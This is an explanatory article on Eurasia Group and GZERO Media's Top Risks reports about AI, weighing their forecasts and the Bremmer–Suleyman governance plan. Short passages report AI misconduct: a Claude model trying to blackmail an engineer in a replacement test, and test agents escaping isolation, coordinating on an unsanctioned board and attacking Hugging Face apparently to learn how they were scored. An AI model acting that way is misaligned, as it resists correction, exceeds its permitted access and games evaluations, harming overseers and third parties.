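# Eurasia Group and GZERO Media on AI as a Political Risk

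## What are Eurasia Group and GZERO Media, and how do they rank political risks?

Eurasia Group is a consultancy in New York that advises investors and companies on politics. Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, founded it in 1998 and is still its president. The public knows the firm mostly through Top Risks, its report each January, which ranks the ten political risks the firm considers most important for the year. Every edition since 2023 has had an entry on artificial intelligence. Eurasia Group set up GZERO Media, its news company, in 2017.

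### What political risk consultants sell

Political risk is the chance that politics will change the value of a business or investment. An election can bring in a government that raises mining taxes, and a war can close a shipping route or lead to sanctions that strand a factory. In *Manufacturing Risk*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Gomart and Pont (2025) quote typical questions from executives, such as whether to pull out of Russia, what might push Xi Jinping to move on Taiwan, and whether the United States could leave NATO. They divide the firms that sell answers into banks, specialist consultancies (some of which employ former diplomats or intelligence officials), and big strategy and audit firms. Eurasia Group is one of the specialist consultancies.

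Eurasia Group's clients range from hedge funds to family businesses and the largest multinationals, according to its *Figuring out how politics affects your business is what we do*. They mainly buy time with country experts, through the meetings, calls and custom briefings listed in the firm's *Political risk advisory*, which also lists daily research, executive workshops and speeches. The firm works on single deals too. If a client wants to buy a company abroad, Eurasia Group can check how the country treats foreign investors and whether the buyer could get its money out again, according to its *Management consulting*.

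It is unclear how big this business can get. Gomart and Pont cite Kenneth Jacobs, a former head of the investment bank Lazard, who thought it would never become a market of several hundred million dollars. Lazard's asset management arm nonetheless opened a geopolitical advisory unit in 2022. Goldman Sachs followed in 2023 and JPMorgan in 2025, according to a January 2026 Reuters story that The Standard in Hong Kong ran as *Geopolitical analysis on the rise for investors as risks multiply*. Jens Larsen, who leads the geo-economics team at Eurasia Group, which sells this kind of analysis, told Reuters that competition was growing but that he still wasn't sure supply was keeping up with demand.

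Bremmer trained in Soviet studies and wrote his Stanford doctorate on Russians in Ukraine. He started Eurasia Group with $25,000, after winning commitments from Exxon, Shell and other large companies, according to a profile in the Armenian General Benevolent Union's *Critical Thinker*. The firm began with a staff of one and a cubicle at the World Policy Institute in New York. It first covered the new states of the former Soviet Union, which explains its name. It opened offices in London in 2000 and Washington in 2005, and now has nine. Partnerships with larger companies spread its research further. A 2011 deal with Bank of America gave some 20,000 financial advisers access to it, and the audit firm KPMG became a partner in 2017. KPMG has since published its own reports on top risks, and Gomart and Pont found that it described the world as being in a "geopolitical recession", Bremmer's phrase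 for the unwinding of the US-led order.

Eurasia Group's *Our story* credits Bremmer with launching an industry and founding the first firm devoted exclusively to explaining politics to investors and companies. The claim to be first depends heavily on the word "exclusively". Gomart and Pont trace professional risk experts back to the 1980s, and business schools were teaching "country risk" (whether a country is safe to invest in and able to pay its debts) long before political risk became fashionable.

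### How the ranking works

Bremmer writes Top Risks with Cliff Kupchan, Eurasia Group's chairman. Each edition ranks ten risks and lists a few "red herrings", widely feared dangers that they expect not to matter much that year. For 2026, Eurasia Group (2026) ranked "US political revolution" first, its term for President Trump's attempt to dismantle the checks on his power. AI came eighth, after China's falling prices and before the stalled North American trade agreement. The red herrings included a US-China conflict and deglobalization.

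AlterNet reported that Bremmer, in a video about the 2026 edition, said the firm ranks risks by "the impact, the likelihood and the imminence, altogether", and that a risk must matter to the whole world to be listed. The method as reported doesn't assign weights to these three factors, so the final order is a judgment.

Imminence strongly affects that order. Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 20% chance of happening within ten years, but only a 0.1% chance this year because nearly all the risk falls late in the decade. A hypothetical nuisance would do 10 units of harm and has a 60% chance of happening this year. Harm multiplied by this year's probability is 1 for the catastrophe and 6 for the nuisance, so the nuisance ranks higher. Over the whole decade, the catastrophe scores 200, while the nuisance can score at most 10 if it can happen only once. Top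 Risks doesn't present its ranking as a calculation like this, but any list that covers a single year will tend to favor imminent risks over larger, later ones.

*Top Risks 2026* ranks AI eighth, although its introduction calls the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created" (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026). The AI entry concerns what AI companies under pressure to make money may do to their users in the near term, and it explicitly sets superhuman machines aside, so its rank is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is overall. The report also doesn't apply the imminence test strictly. Its tenth entry, on water as a weapon, concedes that there may be no single crisis in 2026.

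Eurasia Group hasn't settled on one description of the list. The announcement of the 2026 edition refers to the ten "biggest threats", while *Top Risks 2026* (2026) forecasts the risks "most likely to play out" during the year, which would be a different list. In the conclusion to *Top Risks 2023* (2023), Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that "it's not about prediction". They explained that they start from an accurate picture of where the world is, which rules out many outcomes. The red herrings fit this idea rather well. But Bremmer and Kupchan also promised to come back in December and see how they had done, as one would with a forecast. GZERO Media publishes the results in a year-end self-review, such as *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*.

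The ranking is harder to check because neither it nor its summaries give a probability for any entry. Leaving numbers out is defensible. Gomart and Pont cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and they think geopolitics has more to do with uncertainty. Giving a political revolution a 37% chance of success would suggest more precision than anyone's knowledge could support.

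Forecasts made in words are hard to score, though. On January 3, 2022, Bremmer (2022), in *2022 Top Risks*, called a Russian invasion of Ukraine "quite unlikely". Russia invaded on February 24. He had also placed Russia high on that year's list and warned that Putin might annex the Donbas or move troops into it, so the report can be cited as either a warning or a miss. One common measure of forecast error, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. Bremmer's score is 0.81 if "quite unlikely" meant 10% and about 0.42 if it meant 35%, but readers can't tell which he had in mind.

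The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, also ranks risks each January, but by survey. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people from government, business, academia and other groups. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked eighth for 2026, thirtieth for 2028 and fifth for 2036.

AI's rank dips in the middle partly because the questions differ. For 2026, the Forum counted how many respondents chose each risk as the top one, and 4% was enough for eighth place. For the later dates, it ranked risks by how severe respondents expected them to be. The Forum also suggests that respondents see harm from AI as still fairly distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. But even when the measure stays the same, the choice of time horizon can affect a risk's rank as much as anything known about the risk itself. On the severity measure, AI climbs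 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, while "geoeconomic confrontation" (countries using trade and finance as weapons) drops from first to nineteenth.

AI ranks eighth on both lists for 2026 by coincidence. The Forum counted votes for a broad category, whereas Bremmer and Kupchan made a specific, falsifiable argument about business models. Gomart and Pont consider the Forum's rankings of little use for running a company, but helpful for deciding what companies talk about.

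They also criticize the wider market for geopolitical advice for assuming that globalization will continue despite the turbulence, and for focusing more on building agreement about where to invest than on looking for breaks in the pattern. Their evidence comes mainly from strategy and audit firms, and the criticism only partly fits Eurasia Group. The firm does include deglobalization among its 2026 red herrings, but the first risk on its list, that the United States is dismantling its own political system, is not reassuring to investors.

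### G-Zero

Much of Bremmer's thinking about AI rests on G-Zero, his name for a world in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to lead. The name plays on the G7 and the G20, groups of large economies whose leaders meet to work on common problems. The United States used to act as a kind of "G1", in the words of GZERO Media, and its power backed the rules of trade, finance and security. Bremmer's firm ranked G-Zero first in Top Risks in 2011 and again in 2025, and he published a book on it in 2012. In *Top Risks 2025*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2025) expected the lack of leadership to create power vacuums, embolden rogue actors and make accidents and miscalculation more likely.

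GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer’s Top Risks for 2025* summarizes the three ways out that Bremmer and Kupchan saw. Countries can reform old institutions such as the United Nations, build new ones that reflect today's balance of power, or impose new rules by force. Bremmer and Kupchan thought the challengers to the existing order were concentrating on force.

The lack of a leading power is especially bad for governing technology. Safety rules for a technology that crosses borders are what economists call a public good, something that benefits everybody whether or not they helped to provide it. Every government gains if the rules exist but would rather that others did the work and accepted the limits. A leading power can overcome this reluctance by calling the meeting, covering much of the cost and punishing those who cheat. Without one, each country looks after itself. Bremmer and Kupchan write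 in their 2026 introduction that nearly everyone is busy dealing with problems at home, and that AI has "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination".

I think a missing leader explains a good deal, but it can't explain everything. The overview of the 2023 edition described American military power as unrivalled and the G7 as getting stronger. It also blamed algorithms and social media platforms for damaging civil society in pursuit of profit, and called the United States the leading exporter of such tools. A country can be strong enough to lead and still prefer not to restrain its own companies. Bremmer's "technopolar" idea, that large technology companies now hold some of the power states used to hold alone, partly answers this objection.

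### GZERO Media and who pays for it

GZERO Media covers world affairs for a general audience. It produces a newsletter, GZERO Daily, along with podcasts, videos and Puppet Regime, a satirical series in which puppets play world leaders. Its best-known figure is Bremmer, who hosts the weekly television program GZERO World.

The program airs on public television, but companies and private donors help pay for it. The credits of an August 2026 episode, PBS's *The New Space Race* (2026), name the warehouse owner Prologis as lead sponsor, followed by Cox Enterprises, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation and two individuals, Koo and Patricia Yuen. GZERO also sells partnerships and branded content (material it produces for a paying sponsor). It tells potential sponsors that it has more than 350,000 newsletter subscriptions and that 60% of its audience are executives, partners, vice presidents or directors.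 Many of these people are presumably potential clients of Eurasia Group.

Eurasia Group and its subsidiary, GZERO Media, share a founder and some staff. Bremmer is president of both, and Justin Kosslyn, GZERO's interim publisher, is also a special advisor at Eurasia Group. GZERO properly discloses in its summary of the 2025 report that Willis Sparks has contributed to Top Risks for 20 years and that Eurasia Group is its "parent company". The self-review is therefore a subsidiary's assessment of its parent's work.

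The tie most relevant to readers interested in AI is with Microsoft. GZERO and Microsoft launched Global Stage, a series of panel discussions, in 2020, according to GZERO Media's *Global Stage virtual events return this fall*. The series began with the pandemic and now often deals with AI. In March 2026 GZERO Media announced a panel at the United Nations on unequal access to AI, "sponsored by Microsoft". The announced speakers included Lisa Monaco, Microsoft's president of global affairs, with a GZERO editor as moderator. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was on a GZERO panel at the AI for Good summit that July.

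Eurasia Group itself presented the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit in November 2025 with Microsoft, the Emirati AI company G42 and the Responsible AI Future Foundation. The panel in GZERO Media's *Global Stage at the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit* (2025) had one member from each presenter: Bremmer, Smith, the head of G42 and the chair of the foundation. The moderator came from CNN.

Bremmer also has a personal link to Microsoft through Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind. The two wrote an essay on governing AI in 2023, when Suleyman was running a start-up, Inflection AI. He left in March 2024 to run Microsoft's AI business. When the essay appeared, Microsoft was already GZERO's partner but not yet Suleyman's employer. Readers would want to know about the sponsorship, the shared stages and Suleyman's later job before reading what Bremmer or GZERO has published, but these don't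 show that Microsoft influenced any of it.

Eurasia Group promises analysis free of political bias and of "the influence of private interests", and its *Our values* adds an "agenda-free point of view". GZERO Media calls its news non-partisan and commits on its YouTube channel to transparency and multiple points of view. In practice, the visible safeguard is disclosure, such as naming the sponsor of the March panel. GZERO's public account of its mission and methods contains no rules on whether a sponsor may propose topics or guests, or on how its journalists should cover Eurasia Group.

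## What have the Top Risks reports forecast about AI, and how accurate were they?

Every edition of Top Risks since 2018 has ranked at least one technology risk. Until 2022, AI came up in these entries mostly as something the United States and China were competing over. AI got its own entry in January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bremmer and Kupchan have raised a different concern about it each year since.

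| Year | Entry | Rank | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Global tech cold war | 3 | The US and China race to master AI and supercomputing |
| 2019 | Innovation winter | 6 | Politics cuts the money and talent for new technology |
| 2020 | The Great Decoupling | 2 | The US and Chinese technology sectors separate |
| 2021 | Global data reckoning | 5 | Governments restrict flows of data across borders |
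| 2022 | Technopolar world | 2 | Technology companies, not states, run digital space |
| 2023 | Weapons of mass disruption | 3 | Generative AI fills politics and markets with fakes |
| 2024 | Ungoverned AI | 4 | AI advances faster than efforts to govern it |
| 2025 | AI unbound | 8 | Autonomous systems spread while governments loosen the rules |
| 2026 | AI eats its users | 8 | AI companies exploit their users to make money |

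### The rivalry with China

Bremmer and Kupchan (2018) wrote in *Risk 3* that the winner of the race for AI and supercomputing could dominate the coming decades. They thought the United States still had the best talent but that China was training more technologists. A year later, in *Risk 6*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2019) expected trade barriers, visa limits and privacy rules to reduce investment in new technology and cast doubt on the high share prices of technology companies in 2019. They were clearly wrong about share prices, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by about 35% that year.

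They did better with *Risk 2* (2020), which forecast that the split between the two countries' technology sectors would spread to the wider economy, although GZERO Media (2020) noted in its self-review that this was well underway before the year began. Eurasia Group's *Technopolar world* (2022) is the oddest entry to read now because it has people spending much of their online time in the "metaverse", an immersive version of the web, and mentions AI only in passing, although ChatGPT came out that November.

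Eurasia Group's more technical work on China came from its geo-technology practice, which dates from 2016. Paul Triolo founded and headed the practice, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, and Kevin Allison, a former Reuters and Financial Times journalist, helped set it up. In 2017 Triolo and Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google China, published a paper on Chinese AI. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), it forecast that Beijing would become a co-leader in AI with Silicon Valley. It also forecast that China's advantage in data would be "insurmountable by other countries", since Chinese consumers paid by phone 50 times as often as Americans and used shared bicycles 300 times as often.

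The forecast of shared leadership has held up well. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the consultancy Rhodium Group by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), puts China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models. That may slightly overstate China's position, as Bremmer and Kupchan still had the United States ahead at the frontier in January. The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well, because chatbots learn mostly from text and bicycle rentals produce little of it.

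In Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors* (2020), Triolo and Allison made the more careful forecast that Chinese companies were unlikely to join the top tier of chipmakers within ten years, even though China had earmarked more than $200 billion for the effort. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and Washington was reportedly pressing the Netherlands to keep them from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Goujon and colleagues still rate the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors, so the forecast has held so far, with four years to go. It is also easier to check than most forecasts in Top Risks because it gives a deadline and a specific bottleneck.

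### 2023: a flood of fakes

Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) argues that generative AI makes convincing text, pictures and voices almost free to produce, so their volume grows sharply and most people can no longer tell what is real. It adds that social media companies spread this material because they profit from engagement. Bremmer and Kupchan expected GPT-4 to pass the Turing test reliably, meaning that people chatting with it would take it for a human. They also expected politicians to use large numbers of bots in the Spanish and Pakistani elections, Russia to target Poland's election, and fakes to move financial markets.

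Some of the details were right and others were wrong. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, found that even at its best GPT-4 convinced its judges less than half the time. Pakistan, which is on the list of elections, didn't vote until February 2024. The best-known election fake of 2023, an audio clip in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote, came from Slovakia, which isn't on the list. The forecast about markets was right in a small way, as a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon pushed US shares down for a few minutes in May 2023.

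Bremmer reviewed this entry himself in GZERO Media's *Hold us accountable*. He called it the place where "we were furthest ahead of the curve", because very few political leaders had been thinking about AI a year earlier and by then it was on every government's agenda. Ranking AI third so soon after ChatGPT was a good call. But the entry forecast disinformation, bots and market shocks, not leaders' attention to AI, and in the review Bremmer still wrote that AI "will enable" disinformation on a massive scale.

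### 2024: four reasons why governance would fail

"Ungoverned AI," the firm's fullest argument about the technology, predicted that AI would advance faster than efforts to govern it (Eurasia Group, 2024). It gave four reasons: politics, inertia, defection and technological speed. The overall prediction was right, but the reasons were less accurate.

Bremmer and Kupchan used "politics" to mean that governments would agree only on rules that companies could accept. They expected patchy testing of the largest models, no agreement on how to treat open-source AI, and no duty to assess how AI tools affect people before release. This was about right outside Europe. California's governor vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have required risk assessments for models costing over $100 million to train, and Congress passed no comprehensive law. But the European Union's AI Act came into force in August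 2024. It set lighter duties for open-source models and required impact assessments for some risky uses. Bremmer and Kupchan knew the law was coming, so their forecast of "no requirements" was too strong, although most of the law's duties only started to apply later.

Bremmer and Kupchan used "inertia" to mean fading attention. They predicted that leaders would turn to wars and the economy once AI was no longer "the current thing", and that it would take a major crisis to bring them back. In fact leaders stayed very interested in AI, but they increasingly wanted to profit from it. A year later Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that governments were hesitant to regulate for fear of losing the economic benefits, and pointed out that the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit. This is a different problem from inertia, because a reminder may be enough to make a distracted government act but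 probably won't persuade one that thinks rules will slow growth.

Defection meant that governments and companies would abandon voluntary agreements, or refuse to join them, as the rewards of AI grew. During 2024 the opposite happened, at least on paper, when sixteen AI companies signed new safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May. Defection came in 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the United States and Britain then declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. Bremmer and Kupchan were right about the incentive but a year early, and the change of president probably did more to cause the defection than the profit motive did.

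Technological speed is the only one of the four with a number attached. Eurasia Group had AI capabilities doubling roughly every six months, "three times faster than Moore's law". Moore's law is the rule of thumb that chips double in circuit density about every two years, which is how Triolo and Allison described it. On that definition the comparison is off. Over two years, doubling every six months multiplies capability by 16, while Moore's law multiplies density by two, and the rate of doubling is four times as fast. (It is three times as fast if Moore's law means 18 months, as some people have it.)

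The bigger problem is that Bremmer and Kupchan didn't say what they were measuring. The nearest thing to a test comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, close to their figure of six. The entry also expected GPT-5 in 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. This miss hardly weakens the argument, because in September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

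The entry then named two dangers for the year. One was proliferation, which was a fairly safe prediction. In January 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that anyone with basic technical skills could run a sophisticated model on their own device. They had also expected new countries and companies to acquire breakthrough capabilities, but a year later they still described the frontier as a contest between the United States and China.

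The disinformation forecast was the least accurate. With four billion people voting in 2024, Bremmer and Kupchan expected AI to sow political chaos "on an unprecedented scale", and they thought AI-made and algorithm-driven disinformation was the most likely trigger of a crisis in global democracy. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections that Wired had collected. It found that half weren't meant to deceive anybody, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell et al., 2024), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that such content had measurably changed the American presidential result, though it warned that data was scarce. Subtler damage is still possible, for instance if voters stop believing real recordings, but chaos on the scale Bremmer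 and Kupchan forecast should have been easy to see.

### 2025: "a bit early"

In "AI unbound", Bremmer and Kupchan moved AI down to eighth place but described worse dangers than before. They forecast that governments competing for growth would loosen their rules and that talks between Washington and Beijing would stall. Developers would therefore race to build systems that act with little supervision, and companies would connect them to hospitals, markets and supply chains. The chance of a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable "breakout" would grow. Bremmer and Kupchan expected only hard limits on data, computing power, energy or funding to slow any of this, not rules. A box in the report identified energy as the limit already apparent, and cited a projection that data centers' power demand would grow 160% by 2030.

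Most of the political forecasts came true within months. Trump revoked Biden's order, and no comprehensive federal law replaced it. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, came into wide use. Bremmer and Kupchan also predicted that the most advanced models would show "increasing signs of resistance to human control", and laboratory tests offer some support for this. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model, in a fictional scenario where it was about to be replaced, often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. No catastrophic accident followed, but Bremmer and Kupchan had predicted only that the risk would grow.

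Oddly, Eurasia Group's own news company marked the AI entry down. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* calls AI the "toughest risk to evaluate" because so much development "occurs out of view", and concludes that the forecast "may have been a bit early". It cites as evidence that China got the Trump administration to allow chip exports, and that the Communist Party could manage any disruption AI caused to its politics. Neither point has much to do with whether guardrails kept pace with the technology, which the review itself gives as the entry's argument. Even if AI companies are secretive, laws and treaties are public and could be counted quickly.

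The review of the 2024 edition has the same gap. The entry was about AI governance, but on that subject GZERO Media only remarked on Elon Musk's influence on Trump. It wrote that AI had distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan but that the technologies "remain in their infancy". A technology's infancy tells us little about whether governments are keeping up with it. Pakistan is also a strange example, because the best-known case there was Imran Khan's party cloning his voice, with his approval, so that he could address voters from prison. In Romania, the main evidence concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden payments, although the court that annulled the election also mentioned AI.

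The 2024 review and GZERO's summary of the 2025 report both disclose that Willis Sparks is a longtime contributor to Top Risks. Insiders can still be critical of the forecasts. GZERO Media called "US-China breakdown" the least accurate prediction of 2025, and Bremmer called his energy forecast the biggest miss of 2023. That miss was easy to identify because he and Kupchan had expected oil to pass $100 a barrel, and it peaked just under $95. The AI entries rarely include anything so easy to check, and the 2024 review doesn't mention the obvious exception, GPT-5. Based on past timing, the review of the 2026 forecasts is due around the end of December.

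### 2026: the wrong danger?

"AI eats its users" predicted that financial pressure would lead some AI companies to copy social media, with no rules to stop them. They would put advertising in conversations, offer erotica, and tune chatbots to keep people talking. Bremmer and Kupchan argued that AI companies had promised investors more than the technology could deliver in the short term, and would need roughly ten times their current revenue to justify their spending. Cheap Chinese models were also pushing prices down, and companies preparing to go public would have to show returns. Bremmer and Kupchan expected these practices to damage users' judgment and, eventually, democracy, and wrote that "the threat is not superhuman machines but the decline of thinking, feeling, social humans".

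Bremmer and Kupchan were right that AI companies would turn to advertising for revenue, and it happened quickly. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Bremmer and Kupchan had also warned that users wouldn't be able to tell ads from neutral information. That was too pessimistic if OpenAI keeps its promise to label the ads and separate them from the answers.

Their evidence on AI companions is weaker than it looks. They cite a 2025 survey in which 42% of US high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, and 19% for a romantic relationship. Including friends can make the figure much higher than the share of students who use AI this way. If only 10% of students used AI companions, each student knew the habits of five friends, and friendships were random, about 47% could truthfully answer yes. The survey also measures use, not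 harm, and it would take much longer than a year to find out whether AI is producing the forecast's "angry and alienated generation".

Bremmer and Kupchan thought mass replacement of workers by AI wasn't imminent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, broadly agree, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The entry raises concerns about young people's use of chatbots but omits their job prospects.

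The share offerings took place on schedule. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune. Anthropic fits the entry's theory poorly, because it earns most of its money from business customers and has less reason to keep consumers hooked.

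A box in the report, "Bubble trouble", describes what would happen if investors lost faith. The richest 10% of Americans own 85% of stocks and account for half of consumer spending, so a crash on the scale of 2000 could cut household wealth by 8% and tip the country into recession. This is a useful account of how a crash would spread. Bremmer and Kupchan explicitly declined to predict whether or when one would happen, so neither the rise in Anthropic's shares nor a crash next week would count for or against the box.

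In July, in the most striking AI incident of the year, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident is much closer to the "breakout" of the 2025 entry than to anything in the 2026 one, although the agents weren't superhuman and the result wasn't a catastrophe. GZERO Media's description of the 2025 entry as "a bit early" turned out to be fair, and Bremmer and Kupchan had moved on to another danger six months before the first large example of the old one. Their mistake was to present the two dangers as alternatives, since a company in a hurry to make money can exploit its users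 and also test its agents carelessly.

### Electricity, and what the ranks mean

AI also appears in the second risk in the 2026 report, "Overpowered", on China's lead in batteries, motors, power electronics and the other parts of an electric economy. Bremmer and Kupchan argued that the United States is betting on the best models, while China is betting that intelligence will be a cheap commodity and that the advantage will go to whoever can power it and put it into cars, drones and robots. China generates 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of capacity while the United States added 51.

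That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because most of China's new capacity is renewable, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear capacity running steadily. It is still right that China is ahead. Goujon and colleagues also rank China first in energy and describe it as dominant in connected devices. But they put the G7 and its partners ahead in chips, cloud computing and digital services, so in their assessment China's advantage in electricity has not yet decided the competition.

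AI's fall from third to eighth place is weak evidence of declining concern, because an entry about AI and electricity ranked second. CBS News (2025) reported the drop out of the top five alongside Bremmer's complaint that regulation wasn't keeping up with innovation, which suggests he was still worried. The ranks are relative, so AI could fall four places without becoming any less dangerous. The top four places in 2025 went to the lack of global leadership, Trump's power at home, the rivalry with China, and Trump's economic policy. The fall mostly reflects a judgment that politicians, above all Trump, would do more damage within the year. The ranks also don't follow a single danger over time, because third place in 2023 was for faked content and eighth place in 2026 was for the way chatbots make money.

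## How do Bremmer and Suleyman propose to govern AI, and what has come of it?

Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman want governments and technology companies to govern AI together through three new international bodies. They argue that companies should take part because the largest now hold a kind of sovereignty, an idea Bremmer published in 2021. The United Nations has since created a version of one body, a scientific panel. The other two have only weak, voluntary counterparts.

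### The technopolar idea

In "The Technopolar Moment" (Foreign Affairs, October 2021), Bremmer argued that a handful of technology companies rival states for influence over world affairs. His best example was their response to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer conceded that the East India Company and Exxon had also shaped world politics. But he thought they had worked in physical space and through governments, whereas technology companies built digital space and write its rules. They also supply more and more of the infrastructure that governments need, such as cloud computing and payment systems, according to Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023).

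Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, disagreed within weeks. Clifford's *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains* quotes the shortest version of his argument: "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional." Walt wrote that states decide who goes to war, and that in an emergency people turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. He also argued that companies depend on rules that states make and enforce. In a passage reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he pointed out that Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

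Drezner made a similar case a year later in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. Washington had just restricted chip sales to China against the interests of Apple and Intel, and Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, had publicly endorsed the EU's rules for online platforms.

When Bremmer introduced the essay, he wrote that governments can rein companies in if they are able and willing, because servers, staff and money all sit in some country's territory. His disagreement with Walt is therefore smaller than it looks. Walt was describing power that Bremmer said states have but were mostly choosing not to use.

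In *The Power of Crisis* (2022), Bremmer considered how a leaderless world might still cooperate. He argued that a threat has to be big enough to frighten rivals into working together but not so big that it overwhelms them, and he suggested pandemics, climate change and disruptive technologies as candidates. He narrowed the technopolar claim in his 2023 TED talk, which Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) lists among its background material. In the talk he described three coexisting world orders: a security order led by the United States, an economic order shared among several powers, and a digital order run by technology companies. This version is easier to defend, since Walt's examples of wars and emergencies mostly concern security.

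In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) revised the idea more heavily. In 2021 he had sketched three futures, in which companies would break free of states, states would regain control in a technological cold war, or a technological elite would replace the state. None had fully happened. China had asserted control over its companies, while some technology leaders in the United States were now trying to capture the state rather than escape it. His main evidence was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then received sweeping power over federal agencies. Musk left the government within weeks of the essay's publication and fell out with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Bremmer had warned that the alliance might weaken, but the way it ended fits Walt's view better than his own.

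A more recent dispute, between Anthropic and the Pentagon over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows both the government's power to blacklist a supplier and its reliance on that supplier in a war. According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

### Why AI is hard to govern

In *The AI Power Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman applied this thinking to AI. The paradox is that AI creates problems for governments and keeps making those problems harder to solve.

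AI is hard to govern partly because it advances so quickly. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years and was now five billion times greater. That is probably too high, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing four to five times a year, or one million to ten million times over a decade. Even this lower rate is far faster than Moore's law, and much too fast for lawmakers who need ten years to regulate social media.

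AI is also easy to copy, whereas nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to build or share in secret. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do little to limit its use once a model is public. Nearly all AI is also "dual use", with both civilian and military applications. A system that diagnoses diseases might also help someone create one.

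Bremmer and Suleyman argue that Washington and Beijing each fear falling behind the other more than any harm AI might do at home, so a pause looks like unilateral disarmament. They write that both countries see the contest as zero-sum. If it really were, no agreement could benefit both. Their plan depends on a different situation, in which each country would rather race regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. An agreement can then help, as long as each side can check that the other is keeping to it.

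Bremmer wrote in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* that private businesses and technologists also "have little incentive to self-regulate". They are competing for the same rewards. If many small developers eventually replace today's few large ones, there will be more of them to restrain.

### The five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudential", after the macroprudential policies that protect the financial system as a whole. They aim to limit risks to global stability without stifling innovation, with five principles as a guide.

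The precautionary principle means preventing harms that may be irreversible. Developers would have to prove that their systems are safe above "some reasonable threshold", which the essay doesn't define. Agile governance can adapt as the technology changes. Targeted governance uses different tools for different risks, so officials might intervene in data collection in one case and in sales of advanced chips in another. Precaution and agility can conflict, because a developer can hardly prove that a system meets a standard that the regulator keeps changing.

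Inclusive governance is more contentious. It means technology companies should attend summits and sign agreements alongside states, with scientists, trade unions and civil society also taking part. States would keep a final veto. In *The AI power paradox*, a video about the essay, Bremmer (2023) explained that companies wouldn't get equal votes. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) repeated in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that any structure that left companies out would fail.

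Companies with a seat could use it to weaken the rules, and Suleyman was running an AI company when he and Bremmer proposed the seat. They acknowledge the risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, but say only that governments must guard against it. Bremmer's later work makes that response look inadequate. By 2025 he was describing technology moguls whom Trump had invited to "write (or erase) their own rules".

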